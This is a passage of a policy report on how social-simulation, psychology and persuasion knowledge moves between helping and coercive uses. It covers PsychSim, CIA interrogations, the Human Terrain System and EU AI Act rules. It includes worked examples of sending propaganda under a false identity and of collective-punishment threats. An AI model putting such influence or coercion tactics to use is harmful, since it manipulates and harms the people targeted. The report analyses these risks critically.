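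Propagandists can already persuade people without much belief inference, so some work on mediation adds little that they need. This weakens the claim that a good purpose leaves the risk nearly unchanged, but it does not make propagandists less dangerous. Nguyen suggests techniques such as making a model unlearn certain abilities, to limit the risks of theory of mind while keeping its benefits. Simply making a model worse at inferring beliefs might hurt mediators more than propagandists.

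The experiments on sharing information give some support to the view that the field of application favours good uses. A funder could prefer facilitators that bring out facts over systems that predict how far each person will give way. The Habermas Machine does not fit neatly into either group, because its predictions help produce fair statements but would also help produce unfair ones.

In the steering example, an inspector enforcing the rules would miss the deleted statement if they checked only whether the predictions were accurate or whether the villagers were satisfied. A record of all the candidate statements and votes would reveal the deletion, but only if someone outside the operator's control keeps the record.

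The results also strengthen the concern that a helping role adds risk. o3 struggled to find out what a guarded target knew and wanted, but did well once it had that information. A mediation assistant asks people for this information, and they have good reason to answer honestly. If an operator obtained the private interviews from the river dispute and gave them to a model like o3, the model would no longer have to ask what each village fears or might concede.

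## Social simulation shared by health, education and military programmes

An operator who has stolen both villages' private interviews still has to predict how each village will react to a message. PsychSim, a program from the University of Southern California (USC), simulates these reactions. Researchers have used it to study school bullying and to discourage risky sex, and the US military has paid for versions that train officers and help analysts of psychological operations. Few other programs have served such different purposes for so long, so its history is a good test of how easily social modelling moves from one purpose to another.

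### How the simulation works

A PsychSim scenario consists of agents, each of which stands for a person or a group. According to *PsychSim* (Marsella, Pynadath and Read, 2004), an early description of the program, every agent has:

- a state, such as its power and how far it trusts or supports others, with each feature scored from −1 to 1;
- goals, which are weights on those features or on what other agents do;
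- beliefs about the world and about every other agent, including what that agent believes, any of which may be wrong;
- actions it can take and messages it can send.

To make a decision, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It works out how each possible action would change the world, as it believes the world to be.
2. It simulates how the other agents would respond, using its own models of them.
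3. It continues the simulation for a fixed number of turns.
4. It scores each resulting state by multiplying every feature by its weight and adding the results.
5. It chooses the action with the highest total.

As a formula, where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding in step 4:

*value of an action = goals · next state + goals · the state after that + …*

This is a form of maximising expected utility, the standard rule for rational choice in economics. The agents are not perfectly rational, because they look only a few turns ahead and may hold false beliefs. They also expect one another to plan less than they really do. Marsella and colleagues chose this underestimate partly to save computing time and partly because they think people reason less deeply about others' plans than about their own.

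### A bully and two threats

The main example in the 2004 paper is a classroom with a bully, a victim, a group of onlookers and a teacher. The bully wants power over the victim and wants the onlookers to laugh. Before attacking, the bully predicts whether they will laugh and whether the teacher will punish the attack.

Marsella and colleagues found that when the bully cared equally about power and popularity, a threat to punish the bully alone did not prevent the attack. A threat to punish the whole class did, because the bully then expected to become unpopular. When the bully cared mainly about power, neither threat worked.

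Some invented numbers reproduce this pattern. Suppose an attack gains the bully 3 units of power and 4 of popularity, and punishment subtracts 5 from the bully's score. If the teacher threatens the whole class, the bully loses 2 units of popularity instead of gaining 4. The first bully weights both goals at 1, while the second weights power at 2 and popularity at 0. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Teacher's threat | Bully who wants both | Bully who wants only power |
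|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6 |
| Punish the bully | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Punish the whole class | 3 − 2 − 5 = −4 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

Only the first bully, faced with punishment of the whole class, does better by doing nothing.

The table also shows a problem with using such a model to make predictions. Both bullies attack when the teacher threatens them alone, so a teacher who had seen only that could not tell which kind of bully was in the class. Marsella and colleagues were developing a method to find the settings that best match a real class, but two settings can match past behaviour equally well and predict different responses to a new threat.

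The effective threat is also unfair to the onlookers, but PsychSim takes this into account only if someone includes fairness among the teacher's goals. The same calculation could favour punishing a neighbourhood in an occupied town for hiding a gunman.

### Whether to believe a message

An agent can also try to change what another agent believes. In the classroom, the teacher might tell the bully that the principal will punish any violence. The bully decides whether to believe this by adding up five weighted considerations:

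- whether the message explains past events better than the bully's current beliefs do;
- whether the bully would be better off if it were true;
- whether the sender would gain from being believed;
- how much the bully trusts the sender;
- whether the sender's past actions have helped the bully.

The program calculates the first by replaying the past under both sets of beliefs and comparing the results with what each agent did. It calculates the second by simulating the future under both sets of beliefs.

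*Modeling the Role of Theory of Mind in Social Interaction and Influence*, a set of slides by Pynadath and Marsella from about 2009, applies the same considerations to an Iraqi soldier under Saddam Hussein. The US-led coalition wants the soldier to believe that Saddam cares more about himself than about the Iraqi people, and to go home to a struggling family. The message fits any selfish behaviour the soldier has seen from Saddam, but it is bad news. The soldier can also see that the coalition would gain if soldiers left, because the Iraqi army would be weaker.

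Suppose all five considerations have equal weight and the soldier scores the message as follows. The second sender is a coalition operator posing as the soldier's neighbour. Both this sender and the numbers are invented.

| Consideration | Sent openly by the coalition | Sent by the false neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Fits what the soldier has seen | +3 | +3 |
| Good or bad news | −2 | −2 |
| Sender's gain | −2 | 0 |
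| Trust in the sender | −1 | 0 |
| Past help from the sender | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +2 |

A simulated soldier rejects a message from the coalition but believes the same words from a neighbour. An analyst could use the simulation to find out what caused the rejection, and sending the message under a false identity would be one way to remove that cause. A teacher could use the same simulation to find out why a pupil did not believe a threat.

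In PsychSim, an agent's trust in a sender rises whenever the agent accepts a message from that sender, even a false one. The false neighbour would therefore find it easier to persuade the soldier next time.

### Which use came first?

PsychSim has been used to study school bullying, but Pynadath and Marsella (2013) write in *Socio-Cultural Modeling through Decision-Theoretic Agents with Theory of Mind* that they first applied it to simulating influence campaigns and later used it in training systems. According to their slides, the Pentagon office for special operations and low-intensity conflict paid for a tool for psychological operations analysts and operators, and US Special Operations Command then paid to make it easier to use.

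Other evidence makes the order less clear. The 2004 paper presents the school scenario and does not mention psychological operations. An early project page, Information Sciences Institute's *PsychSim*, describes the purpose as computational social science. These accounts are compatible if the school scenario was a demonstration and the influence tool was the first application for a customer. Marsella and colleagues had only "begun" to explore theories of bullying with the program and planned to start evaluating it.

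The slides credit the National Science Foundation and the Air Force and Army research offices, so both civilian and military money supported the work. They also list a language trainer funded by the defence research agency DARPA, and a program funded by the National Institute of Mental Health to teach young adults to avoid risky behaviour. The defence company Lockheed Martin paid for a related study of trust and information sharing between organisations.

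If the influence tool came first, the civilian uses did little to make it possible, because the military had already paid for what it wanted. In the formula for added risk, the share of harm that would not have happened without the health and education projects is therefore small. Transfer from military to civilian use can even be beneficial, since a health researcher gets a program that a defence budget helped to build. But civilian projects can also improve a shared program, and the military can then use the improvements.

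### Teaching soldiers to negotiate

The Army used PsychSim in BiLAT, a game in which American soldiers practise negotiating with Iraqi officials. Kim, Hill and colleagues (*BiLAT*, 2009) drew the game's negotiating principles largely from *Getting to Yes*, a civilian handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury. They compared these principles with the methods of expert negotiators among Army officers and found that the two agreed. One principle is to look for what the other side needs instead of arguing over its first demand. For example, if a town leader will not send out security patrols, a joint patrol might serve both sides.

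In one scenario, a hospital is under threat and the police will not help. If the player first visits Na'eema, one of the doctors, her superior, Aziz, is offended and complains that the player should have come to him. The player then has to repair the relationship before Aziz will bargain. If the talks go well, Aziz agrees to keep the hospital open in return for help with the police chief.

PsychSim controlled only the bargaining. Each character weighed its own satisfaction with a deal against the player's, so the developers could create a tough negotiator by giving more weight to the character's own satisfaction. The developers wrote separate rules for greetings, small talk and gifts, and built a tutor that commented on the player's choices. They stopped third parties from acting during a negotiation, although a character could still consider how a deal would affect those parties.

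The School for Command Preparation at Fort Leavenworth received the first version of the game in October 2006 and began training senior officers with it in January 2007, according to Durlach, Wansbury and Wilkinson in *Cultural Awareness and Negotiation Skills Training*. In the main test, almost a year later, 31 soldiers at Fort Drum rated possible actions in nine written situations before and after playing. Soldiers who had never negotiated in a non-Western culture moved closer to the experts' ratings, but soldiers with that experience did not improve.

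The study had no comparison group, and the soldiers also had a briefing and some help from staff, so Kim and colleagues credit the whole experience, not the game alone. The test measured soldiers' judgement on paper, so it does not show whether they negotiated better in Iraq. It also provides little evidence about PsychSim, because much of what the soldiers learned about customs and preparation came from other parts of the game.

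### Simulating a town at war

UrbanSim used PsychSim on a much larger scale. The player commands a battalion in a fictional town and decides each day whom to meet, what to repair and where to patrol. The Atlantic's *SimCity Baghdad* (2010) describes a game played by lieutenant colonels who had served in Iraq. They struggle with a mayor named Sadiq, whom one of them considers corrupt. While they discuss what to do about him, a suicide bomber kills 20 police recruits, and the townspeople's anger shifts from the insurgents to the American troops.

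McAlinden, Pynadath and Hill report in *UrbanSim* that the basic scenario had 92 agents and about 4,700 possible actions. Experts on Iraqi and Afghan culture created the population without having to program it. McAlinden, Gordon and colleagues explain in *UrbanSim* that these experts could start from general types such as a mayor, a neighbourhood or an insurgent group. They then changed details such as how safe a neighbourhood was, or whether the mayor sided with the insurgents.

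The developers also wanted players to face particular situations, which were hard to produce reliably with so many independent agents. They added a second system that inserted events from 64 stories told by five former battalion commanders. In one story, a woman and a child carried out a suicide bombing at a police recruitment site. The commander collected photographs of children killed in similar attacks and had them printed on pamphlets blaming the insurgents. The commander said that public opinion then turned and suicide bombings became less frequent.

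The developers turned this story into two events, the bombing and the pamphlet campaign. The bombing could occur if the insurgents' power was above 0.1 and the player had ordered police recruitment. It lowered the neighbourhood's safety and its support for the coalition by 0.2 each, and police strength by 0.1. These numbers make a commander's experience usable in a lesson, but they don't measure how a real town responds to a bombing or a pamphlet.

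McAlinden, Pynadath and Hill write that UrbanSim was "not a mission rehearsal tool" and did not need an accurate, validated model of society, because its purpose was to teach critical thinking. A simulated mayor can be useful in a classroom if his behaviour is plausible, but a planner who wants to know what a real mayor will do needs a much more accurate model.

The Army adopted UrbanSim into its games programme in 2011, and USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *UrbanSim* lists five training sites. The evidence that it improved officers' skills is unclear. Sandifer, Vershinin and Weiland (2013) tested it with 40 junior officers and report that it can improve their counterinsurgency skills beyond the standard course, but their abstract also says they accepted the hypothesis that it does not.

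McAlinden, Gordon and colleagues suggest adapting the approach to help police reduce gang violence. Moving it from war to public safety would not necessarily make it benign. Police could use the simulation to find out which services would reduce violence, or which threats would make a neighbourhood hand over its young men.

### A game about shame and risk

The health application had a different aim and was tested much more rigorously. SOLVE, which USC lists among PsychSim's uses, is a series of interventions to help young men who have sex with men avoid HIV. NIMH funded a version with AI-controlled animated characters. The player goes to a virtual party, meets possible partners and practises discussing condoms. If the player makes a risky choice, a character interrupts and challenges it, while accepting the player's desires as normal.

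Christensen, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing shame in a game that predicts HIV risk reduction*, randomly assigned men aged 18 to 24 to play the game or wait, and analysed data from 921 participants. After adjustment for each man's starting level, average shame on a five-point scale fell by 0.08 points in the game group and rose by 0.07 in the waiting group. Men whose shame fell more also tended to reduce their risky behaviour more over the next three months, but the game had no significant direct effect on that behaviour.

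Two earlier versions of SOLVE used human actors, and both reduced risky behaviour in randomised trials. The animated version may have been less effective, but it also reached a national sample over the internet, while the earlier versions reached people in Los Angeles under closer supervision. *Online interventions to address HIV and other sexually transmitted and blood‐borne infections*, a systematic review, also reports technical faults and a retention rate of 69%.

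The trial tested the whole game, so it cannot show how much PsychSim contributed. But the health researchers assigned participants at random, had a university ethics board review the study and followed up after three months, while the tests of the military training systems were small and measured mainly short-term learning. The field of application made a difference here because health research has stricter standards for testing whether an intervention works.

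### What moved between the uses

The table compares what each project added and how far anyone tested it.

| Use | Funder | What developers added | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bullying | None named in the 2004 paper | Four agents and their goals | Demonstration |
| Psychological operations | Pentagon special operations office, then Special Operations Command | An easier interface | Separate evaluation of country modelling |
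| BiLAT | Army | Customs, dialogue and a tutor | 31 soldiers, before and after |
| UrbanSim | Army | A town, commanders' stories and a tutor | 40 junior officers |
| SOLVE | NIMH | Animated characters, scenes and health messages | Randomised trial with 921 men |

The research organisation MITRE built its own model with PsychSim to evaluate country modelling. Pynadath and Marsella mention this in their slides but give no result, so the slides are not evidence that PsychSim could predict how a country would respond to propaganda. They intended PsychSim to help experts explore several possible outcomes rather than make a single prediction.

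The reasoning method was easy to reuse, since the same calculation can represent a bully or a soldier. Most of the effort went into the content, such as what an Iraqi administrator considers rude or what a young man might say on a first date. An operator who obtained the bullying scenario would still need to know a great deal about the two villages to simulate them. But the operator might get much of that knowledge from a mediator's interviews, which is another reason for a mediator to protect or delete them.

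PsychSim's developers also tried to make it easier for others to add such content. One of their slides reads, "We want to lose our jobs as modelers." A simple interface helps peacebuilders and propagandists alike if they can't program. Special Operations Command paid for this kind of improvement, and any project that used the improved version could have benefited from it.

The program is an open-source library, so outsiders can now use it too. It has supported simulations of hurricane response, terrorist attacks and search-and-rescue teams, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *PsychSim*. The project leader, Nik Gurney, also wrote *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute plans to use PsychSim to make AI systems better teammates and to model both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

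### What the US military has asked for since

Later American programmes sought both to help people understand one another and to influence them. DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding programme aimed to develop software that could help prevent misunderstandings in negotiations between people from different cultures. It funded a team at Columbia University called CHARM (Cross-Cultural Harmony through Affect and Response Mediation). The intended users included American military personnel.

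DARPA's later Theory of Mind effort, known as Kallisti, was more openly strategic. It sought to model adversaries so that decision-makers could find ways to deter them or give them incentives to act differently. Such models could help prevent a war, for example by showing that a threat would provoke an opponent instead of restraining them, but they could also help a government coerce a weaker state.

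In 2025 The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technologies it wanted, including AI agents that could increase the scale of its influence operations. The command also wanted to simulate how audiences would respond to its messages. It had already funded similar simulations with PsychSim, as had the Pentagon's special operations office before it. The document is good evidence that the command wanted these technologies, but not that anyone has built them or that they work.

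Before a government relies on such a simulation to choose a policy, it should require evidence that the model correctly predicts events its developers did not use to build or adjust it. The government should also know how much the answer changes when the agents' assumed goals change. The bullying example would fail this second check because the threat to the whole class works on one plausible bully but not the other.

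A mediator has good reason to insist on both checks, because a bad prediction could lead one side to walk out of peace talks. An influence operator can be less careful, using the simulation only to choose ten versions of a rumour and then sending them to small groups of villagers to see which one spreads.

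## Psychology and anthropology in interrogation and war

Unlike a simulation, a psychologist or an anthropologist can refuse a job, and both professions have codes of ethics to guide that choice. If the aim of healing or understanding people can limit how others use knowledge about them, we would expect it to do so in these professions. American interrogators and soldiers drew on both after 2001, and British police have borrowed a counselling method to question terrorism suspects.

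### Dogs that did not jump

Research on helplessness began by accident in the 1960s. According to *From helplessness to controllability*, a history by some of the original researchers, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a shock to the feet. They later put the dogs in a box where they could end the shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Other dogs learned to jump easily, but most of these dogs never did. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, who worked in the same laboratory, investigated why and concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. This idea, "learned helplessness", later became an influential explanation of depression.

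Seligman (2018) describes the work as research "created to relieve helplessness and depression". It started as basic research on how animals learn and took on that purpose later. By 2002 Seligman's lectures covered how to induce helplessness in a laboratory, when it is permanent, how to immunise against it and how to cure it. A therapist mostly needs the cure, while an interrogator who wants to break someone would look first at how to induce helplessness. Knowledge of how to cure it is hard to separate from knowledge of how to induce it, because researchers cannot test a cure without first producing helplessness.

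### A school for resisting interrogation

The interrogators' methods came largely from SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape), a military training programme that prepares American personnel for capture by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) describes instructors stripping students, hooding them, disrupting their sleep and putting them in painful positions. The Navy's school had also used waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning, on some students. Part of the programme was based on methods Chinese interrogators used in the Korean War to extract false confessions from American prisoners.

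The knowledge had already moved from coercion to protection, and American officials now used it for coercion again. In December 2001 the Pentagon's general counsel's office asked the agency that oversees SERE training for information on "exploitation" of detainees. In July 2002 the office asked about the physical pressures used in the training, and a Pentagon lawyer later confirmed that one aim was to "reverse engineer" them. That September, SERE instructors trained interrogators and behavioural scientists from the Guantánamo Bay detention camp. Two of the scientists then drafted a memo proposing new interrogation techniques, and one of the two recalled that a memo without coercive techniques "wasn't going to go very far".

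The techniques needed almost no adaptation. A draft procedure at Guantánamo reasoned that tactics used to "break" students would also break real detainees. But the training had protections that the interrogators could leave out:

- Staff screened students' physical and mental health beforehand.
- The schools limited how often, how long or how hard instructors could apply certain techniques.
- Psychologists watched and could intervene.
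- Students had volunteered, and could stop the treatment with a special phrase.

In December 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the techniques that officials at Guantánamo had requested, apparently without written guidance on how to apply them.

Officials also reused evidence about SERE training. Jay Bybee, who signed the Justice Department's August 2002 opinion approving the CIA's techniques, said an assessment of how the training affected students had informed it. The students were screened volunteers who knew the exercise would end, so their reactions were a poor guide to how prisoners would react.

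Lawyers did more than psychologists to slow the military's programme. All four armed services raised legal concerns. In January 2003, Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, told the Pentagon that he would sign a memo recording his objections unless it suspended the techniques. Rumsfeld then withdrew the authorisation he had given in December. He issued a new interrogation policy for Guantánamo later that year.

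### The CIA's two psychologists

The CIA hired two psychologists from the SERE programme, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, to design and run its own interrogations. Neither man had worked as an interrogator. They drew up the list of techniques, used them on detainees, and judged whether detainees were psychologically fit to undergo more, including some they had interrogated themselves. Their company received $81 million. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the main public account, counted at least 119 detainees and found that the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39 of them.

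The committee also found the techniques ineffective for gaining accurate information or cooperation, according to Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*. This is unsurprising, since the methods had roots in false confessions, and the CIA had concluded before 2001 that coercion would probably produce false answers. Republicans on the committee called the report biased and objected that its staff had not talked to key witnesses, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The staff relied on more than six million pages of CIA material and on interviews that others had conducted.

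The CIA never ran a proper test, which might have settled the matter. Two senior officers who assessed the programme decided that they could not measure the techniques' effectiveness without breaking federal rules on human experiments, although those rules did not stop the CIA from using the techniques.

The formula for added risk misses cases like this one because it counts harm only when an adaptation succeeds. By the committee's account, this adaptation failed to achieve its aim but still did great harm. Similarly, an army that badly adapted a mediation assistant for questioning prisoners could hurt them without learning anything.

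It is less certain how much of the harm depended on the psychologists. In *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, Luban and Newell (2020) dispute the usual story that the two contractors, Mitchell and Jessen, originated the programme. They also argue that commentators focus too much on the official list of techniques and too little on other violence and the conditions of confinement. If they are right, the CIA might have abused many of the same people without the two psychologists.

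### What Seligman did, knew and denies

In December 2001 Seligman hosted a meeting of academics on how to counter terrorism. Mitchell and Kirk Hubbard, a CIA official, attended, though Seligman says he did not invite them. The next spring Hubbard and a lawyer visited Seligman and asked him at length about learned helplessness. Hubbard says he also came with Mitchell and Jessen that April. Seligman accepts this but has no memory of it. In May Seligman spoke without pay for three hours to about 100 people at a SERE conference in San Diego.

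Seligman says the visitors wanted to help captured Americans resist interrogation, and that nobody mentioned using the research on detainees. Hubbard and Mitchell confirm that they never discussed interrogations with him. The most detailed outside inquiry is by lawyers whom the American Psychological Association (APA) hired to investigate its own conduct. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) thought it would have been hard not to suspect that the CIA might use the theory on others, but said they did not know enough to say what Seligman knew or thought at the time.

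The philosopher Tamsin Shaw is more critical of Seligman. In *‘Learned Helplessness’ & Torture* (Seligman and Shaw, 2016), an exchange of letters, the two disagree about his part in the programme, and Shaw stresses that he was in direct contact with its architects as they were devising it. This contact shows that he could have helped them, but not that he knowingly did.

Accounts also differ on whether the programme used Seligman's theory of learned helplessness at all. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Mitchell and Jessen based their theories of interrogation on it. Seligman calls this false and cites Mitchell's denial. Hoffman and colleagues found that Mitchell was very interested in applying the theory to uncooperative detainees, which makes some influence likely.

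On Seligman's account, no code of ethics would have required him to refuse. He was asked to help protect prisoners, and the people who asked were connected to a real programme with that purpose. An AI developer who screened customers by their stated purpose would probably have approved them too.

### How the psychologists' association kept its rules loose

The APA's revised ethics code, which took effect in June 2003, let psychologists follow the law, including military orders, when they could not resolve a conflict between the law and their ethical duties. This created a possible excuse for abuse, which critics called a "Nuremberg defense". Hoffman and colleagues found that the code's drafters had proposed the change in October 2000, mainly to protect therapists who received court orders for patients' records.

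In 2005, after reports of abuse at Guantánamo, an APA task force wrote 12 guidelines on psychologists in national security. The board adopted them within a week. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed more than 50,000 documents, interviewed 148 people, and concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department wanted. The main motive was to please a department that gave psychologists jobs, grants and contracts. The investigators found that the APA officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more, but did not find that they intended to support torture.

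Military psychologists justified their involvement partly by their helping role, arguing that their presence made interrogations safer because they would notice if an interrogator was drifting into abuse. They may have sincerely believed this, and some may have prevented harm. But the guidelines also allowed them to make interrogations more effective. In 2005, one influential military member of the task force would not rule out sleep deprivation or stress positions, and he still would not when the investigators interviewed him ten years later.

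The CIA found its own way around the code. When the head of its medical office complained about Mitchell's role, officials asked for an opinion from Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist who had long worked for the agency. Gravitz wrote that a psychologist also has obligations to groups, "such as the Nation", which satisfied the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre. If the nation counts as a client, a duty to protect clients can justify harming a prisoner. The code's wording was as open to broad interpretation as "peaceful purposes" in the reactor agreement with India.

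Discipline was no stronger. When someone filed a complaint against Mitchell in 2005, the ethics office found three members named James Mitchell and did not check whether one was the man in the news. One of them was, and he resigned nine months later while the complaint was still pending. The office kept another complaint, about the Guantánamo psychologist John Leso, open for six years and then closed it without a full investigation. A state licensing board had also declined to act.

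In August 2015, a month after the Hoffman report, the APA's council voted to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban came almost eight years after the CIA last used its techniques, in November 2007. According to *In the Literature* (2015), the Hoffman review followed a decade of scrutiny, mainly by journalists and activists.

The report remains contested. Hoffman and colleagues issued a revised version that September, and the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page presents a task force's challenge to the report's accuracy and completeness. The society, a division of the APA, regards the policy changes as reactive and says psychologists' support for interrogations can help prevent attacks. That argument supports allowing some supervised work, but it does not explain why the ethics office investigated complaints so poorly.

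### Social scientists in counterinsurgency

In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a large study of what causes revolts in developing countries and how governments might prevent them. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, who was teaching in Chile, refused an invitation to take part and alerted Chilean colleagues. Meanwhile, a recruiter had approached academics there without disclosing the Army's role. Protests followed, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project in July 1965, before the main research had begun. Galtung's refusal and the publicity stopped the project, rather than disciplinary action by a professional body.

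The Human Terrain System went much further, attaching teams that included social scientists to Army combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007. Supporters said commanders who understood local people would find less violent ways to reach their goals, such as job training for widows who might otherwise depend on insurgents. The commander of one brigade in Afghanistan said its combat operations had fallen by 60% after a team arrived. The drop is encouraging, but he had no comparison group, and a brigade's operations can fall for many reasons.

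The American Anthropological Association says it set up a commission on work with security agencies in November 2005, before the Army's first Human Terrain team deployed. The association's board judged the Army's programme before the commission reported. Its *Executive Board Statement on the Human Terrain System Project* (2007), issued that October, expressed disapproval of the programme and concluded that it would probably lead anthropologists to violate their code, which requires them to do no harm to the people they study. The commission's report, in late 2007, neither endorsed nor opposed work with security agencies in general.

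The board reasoned that people in a war zone may not feel free to refuse an interview with someone who arrives with soldiers. It also reasoned that an anthropologist on a team owes duties to the military as well as to the people interviewed, and that commanders might use the findings to choose targets. Programme leaders said the data were open and unclassified. But their deputy director acknowledged that a brigade's planning was classified, so outsiders could not check how commanders used the data.

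*Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a commentary from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argued that the statement came more from opposition to the Iraq War than from serious thought about academics and the military. The war probably did influence some critics, but the concern about consent would apply in any war, including one that anthropologists supported.

A later report from the association expressed "serious doubts" about the programme, according to *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*. The Army kept the programme until 2014, when American forces were leaving Afghanistan. The association's objections may have discouraged some anthropologists from joining, but the association does not license anthropologists, and the Army could hire people from other fields. Public evidence does not show whether the teams saved more lives than they endangered.

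The method needed little adaptation, since the teams still interviewed people and described their communities, but the results went to different recipients. A mediation assistant would likewise need little adaptation if its summaries of what villagers fear went to an army.

### A counselling method in the interview room

Motivational interviewing began as a way to help people with drinking problems. The counsellor listens, avoids arguing and draws out the client's own reasons to change. The persuasive agent that Ma and colleagues built uses some of these techniques, and British researchers have studied the same approach in interviews with terrorism suspects.

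Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) studied 418 recorded interviews, totalling 288 hours, by 58 police interrogators. They scored the interrogators' use of five strategies from motivational interviewing, including empathy, respect for the suspect's autonomy and "evocation", or drawing out the suspect's own views. Interrogators who used these strategies more had suspects who cooperated more and gave more useful information. Suspects gave less information when interrogators showed even a little hostile or otherwise unhelpful behaviour.

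A later study reached a similar result. The researchers analysed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects, according to the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*. They assessed specific counselling skills separately from the general attitude behind them. The team also trains interviewers in its method, ORBIT, and reports in CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews* that it has analysed more than 1,000 hours of footage in all.

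These are real interviews with people who had strong reasons to stay silent, which makes them more informative than role-plays with students. But the researchers could not randomly assign interviewers to be kind. It is easier to be patient with a talkative suspect, so the interviewers' kindness may partly be a result of the suspects' talking. The same group developed the method and tested it. British law forbids torture, so the studies cannot directly compare rapport with the CIA's methods.

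The method borrowed from counselling brought some restraint. Counsellors avoid pressure because people who feel pushed tend to defend what they are doing, and suspects seem to react similarly. An interviewer who stops being respectful therefore loses some of the method's effect. In contrast, an interrogator could apply SERE techniques without the protections students had, such as a stop phrase.

But the counsellor's duty to the client did not carry over to interrogation. A counsellor uses empathy to help a client with a drinking problem reach a goal that is good for the client, whereas a detective may use it to obtain evidence that sends the suspect to prison. That can be legitimate, because the public has an interest in catching terrorists and the law gives suspects a lawyer, a recorded interview and the right to silence. A secret police force could use the same empathy, without those protections,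 to get a dissident to name friends.

The same distinction applies to AI. An assistant trained to respect people's choices might keep doing so when an operator uses it to persuade someone, if respect works better than pressure. This could make the assistant less abusive, but it would not make the operator's goal any better for that person.

### Did the codes act in time?

The cases differ more in who intervened than in how easily the methods transferred.

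| Case | What transferred | Adaptation needed | Professional response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERE and CIA interrogations | Coercive techniques and psychologists' authority | Removing students' protections | Loose guidelines in 2005, ban in 2015 |
| Human Terrain System | Interviews and knowledge of local society | Working with soldiers and reporting to commanders | Commission before deployment, formal objection afterwards |
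| Rapport-based interviewing | Counselling skills | Training police and scoring interviews | No comparable ban, with limits set mainly by law |

The anthropologists' association acted sooner than the APA, but it had less power over its members' careers. The psychologists had licences, complaints procedures and a written code, but the people in charge of the code did not want to use it against an important patron. An early warning and an enforceable penalty would have been more useful together.

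### What a licence has that software does not

A professional licence belongs to a named person, and if a board revokes it, that person loses the benefit of years of training and much of their income. A model has no career to lose, and its user often risks losing only an account.

Professionals can also owe a duty to the person they deal with even when someone else is paying. Army anthropologists work for a commander but are still supposed to protect the villagers who answer their questions. Most software companies deal only with their customers, and the person who reads an AI-written message often has no relationship with the company that built the model. A developer can train a model to consider that person's interests, but someone with the model's weights can undo this training, and no licensing board enforces it.

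A project that needs professionals has to recruit them, and each one can refuse, object or talk to a journalist. Galtung's refusal helped to end Project Camelot. CIA medical staff and interrogators questioned their programme's safety or effectiveness, although managers usually overrode them. Some AI models also refuse harmful work, but an operator who finds a version that complies can run thousands of copies without having to persuade each one.

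A psychologist in an interrogation room can see the prisoner's condition and ask what happens next. A model given a written summary has only the information in it, so an operator could ask it to help a "client" overcome resistance without mentioning that the client is a prisoner.

These advantages are real, but they mattered less than the APA's tens of thousands of members might suggest, because the CIA needed only two willing psychologists. In 2007 the agency agreed to protect their company from legal liability, and it later paid more than $1 million under that agreement.

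## Rules on the use of AI models in practice

The CIA needed only two willing psychologists, and an operator looking for an AI model that will comply has many to choose from. The rules that might stop the operator are product laws, companies' terms of use, and the licences that come with downloaded models, all of which depend partly on what someone says a model is for.

### How the EU's AI Act uses purpose

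The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates most AI systems according to their "intended purpose", which is the use the provider has in mind. Evidence of this purpose includes the provider's instructions, technical documents and advertisements. If a company advertises a chatbot as a treatment for anxiety, calling it entertainment in the terms of service isn't enough to make entertainment its intended purpose.

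The Act classes AI systems with certain purposes as "high-risk". Their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which small firms in helping fields might otherwise never do. The list of high-risk uses includes, under the same heading, AI that helps resolve disputes outside court and AI meant to influence how people vote. For dispute resolution, a recital (an explanatory paragraph of the Act) limits the high-risk category to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. An assistant that helps an arbitrator impose a binding agreement on the two villages would probably count as high-risk, but one that suggests wording to their councils might not.

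The table shows how the Act would probably treat the same persuasive assistant under different descriptions.

| Stated purpose | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| General conversation | Duties for the underlying model, and a duty to tell users they are talking to AI |
| Wellbeing and companionship | The same |
| Treating depression | Medical device rules, plus high-risk duties if the device needs an outside check before sale |
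| Binding dispute resolution | High-risk duties |
| Influencing voters | High-risk duties |
| Military use only | Outside the Act |

The high-risk duties have not started yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the amendments delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as dispute resolution, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments kept every rule already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

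General-purpose models need different treatment because they have no single intended purpose. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended text, defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of such a model has to document it and inform the companies that build on it. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer also has to assess and reduce such risks. A voluntary code from July 2025 names harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

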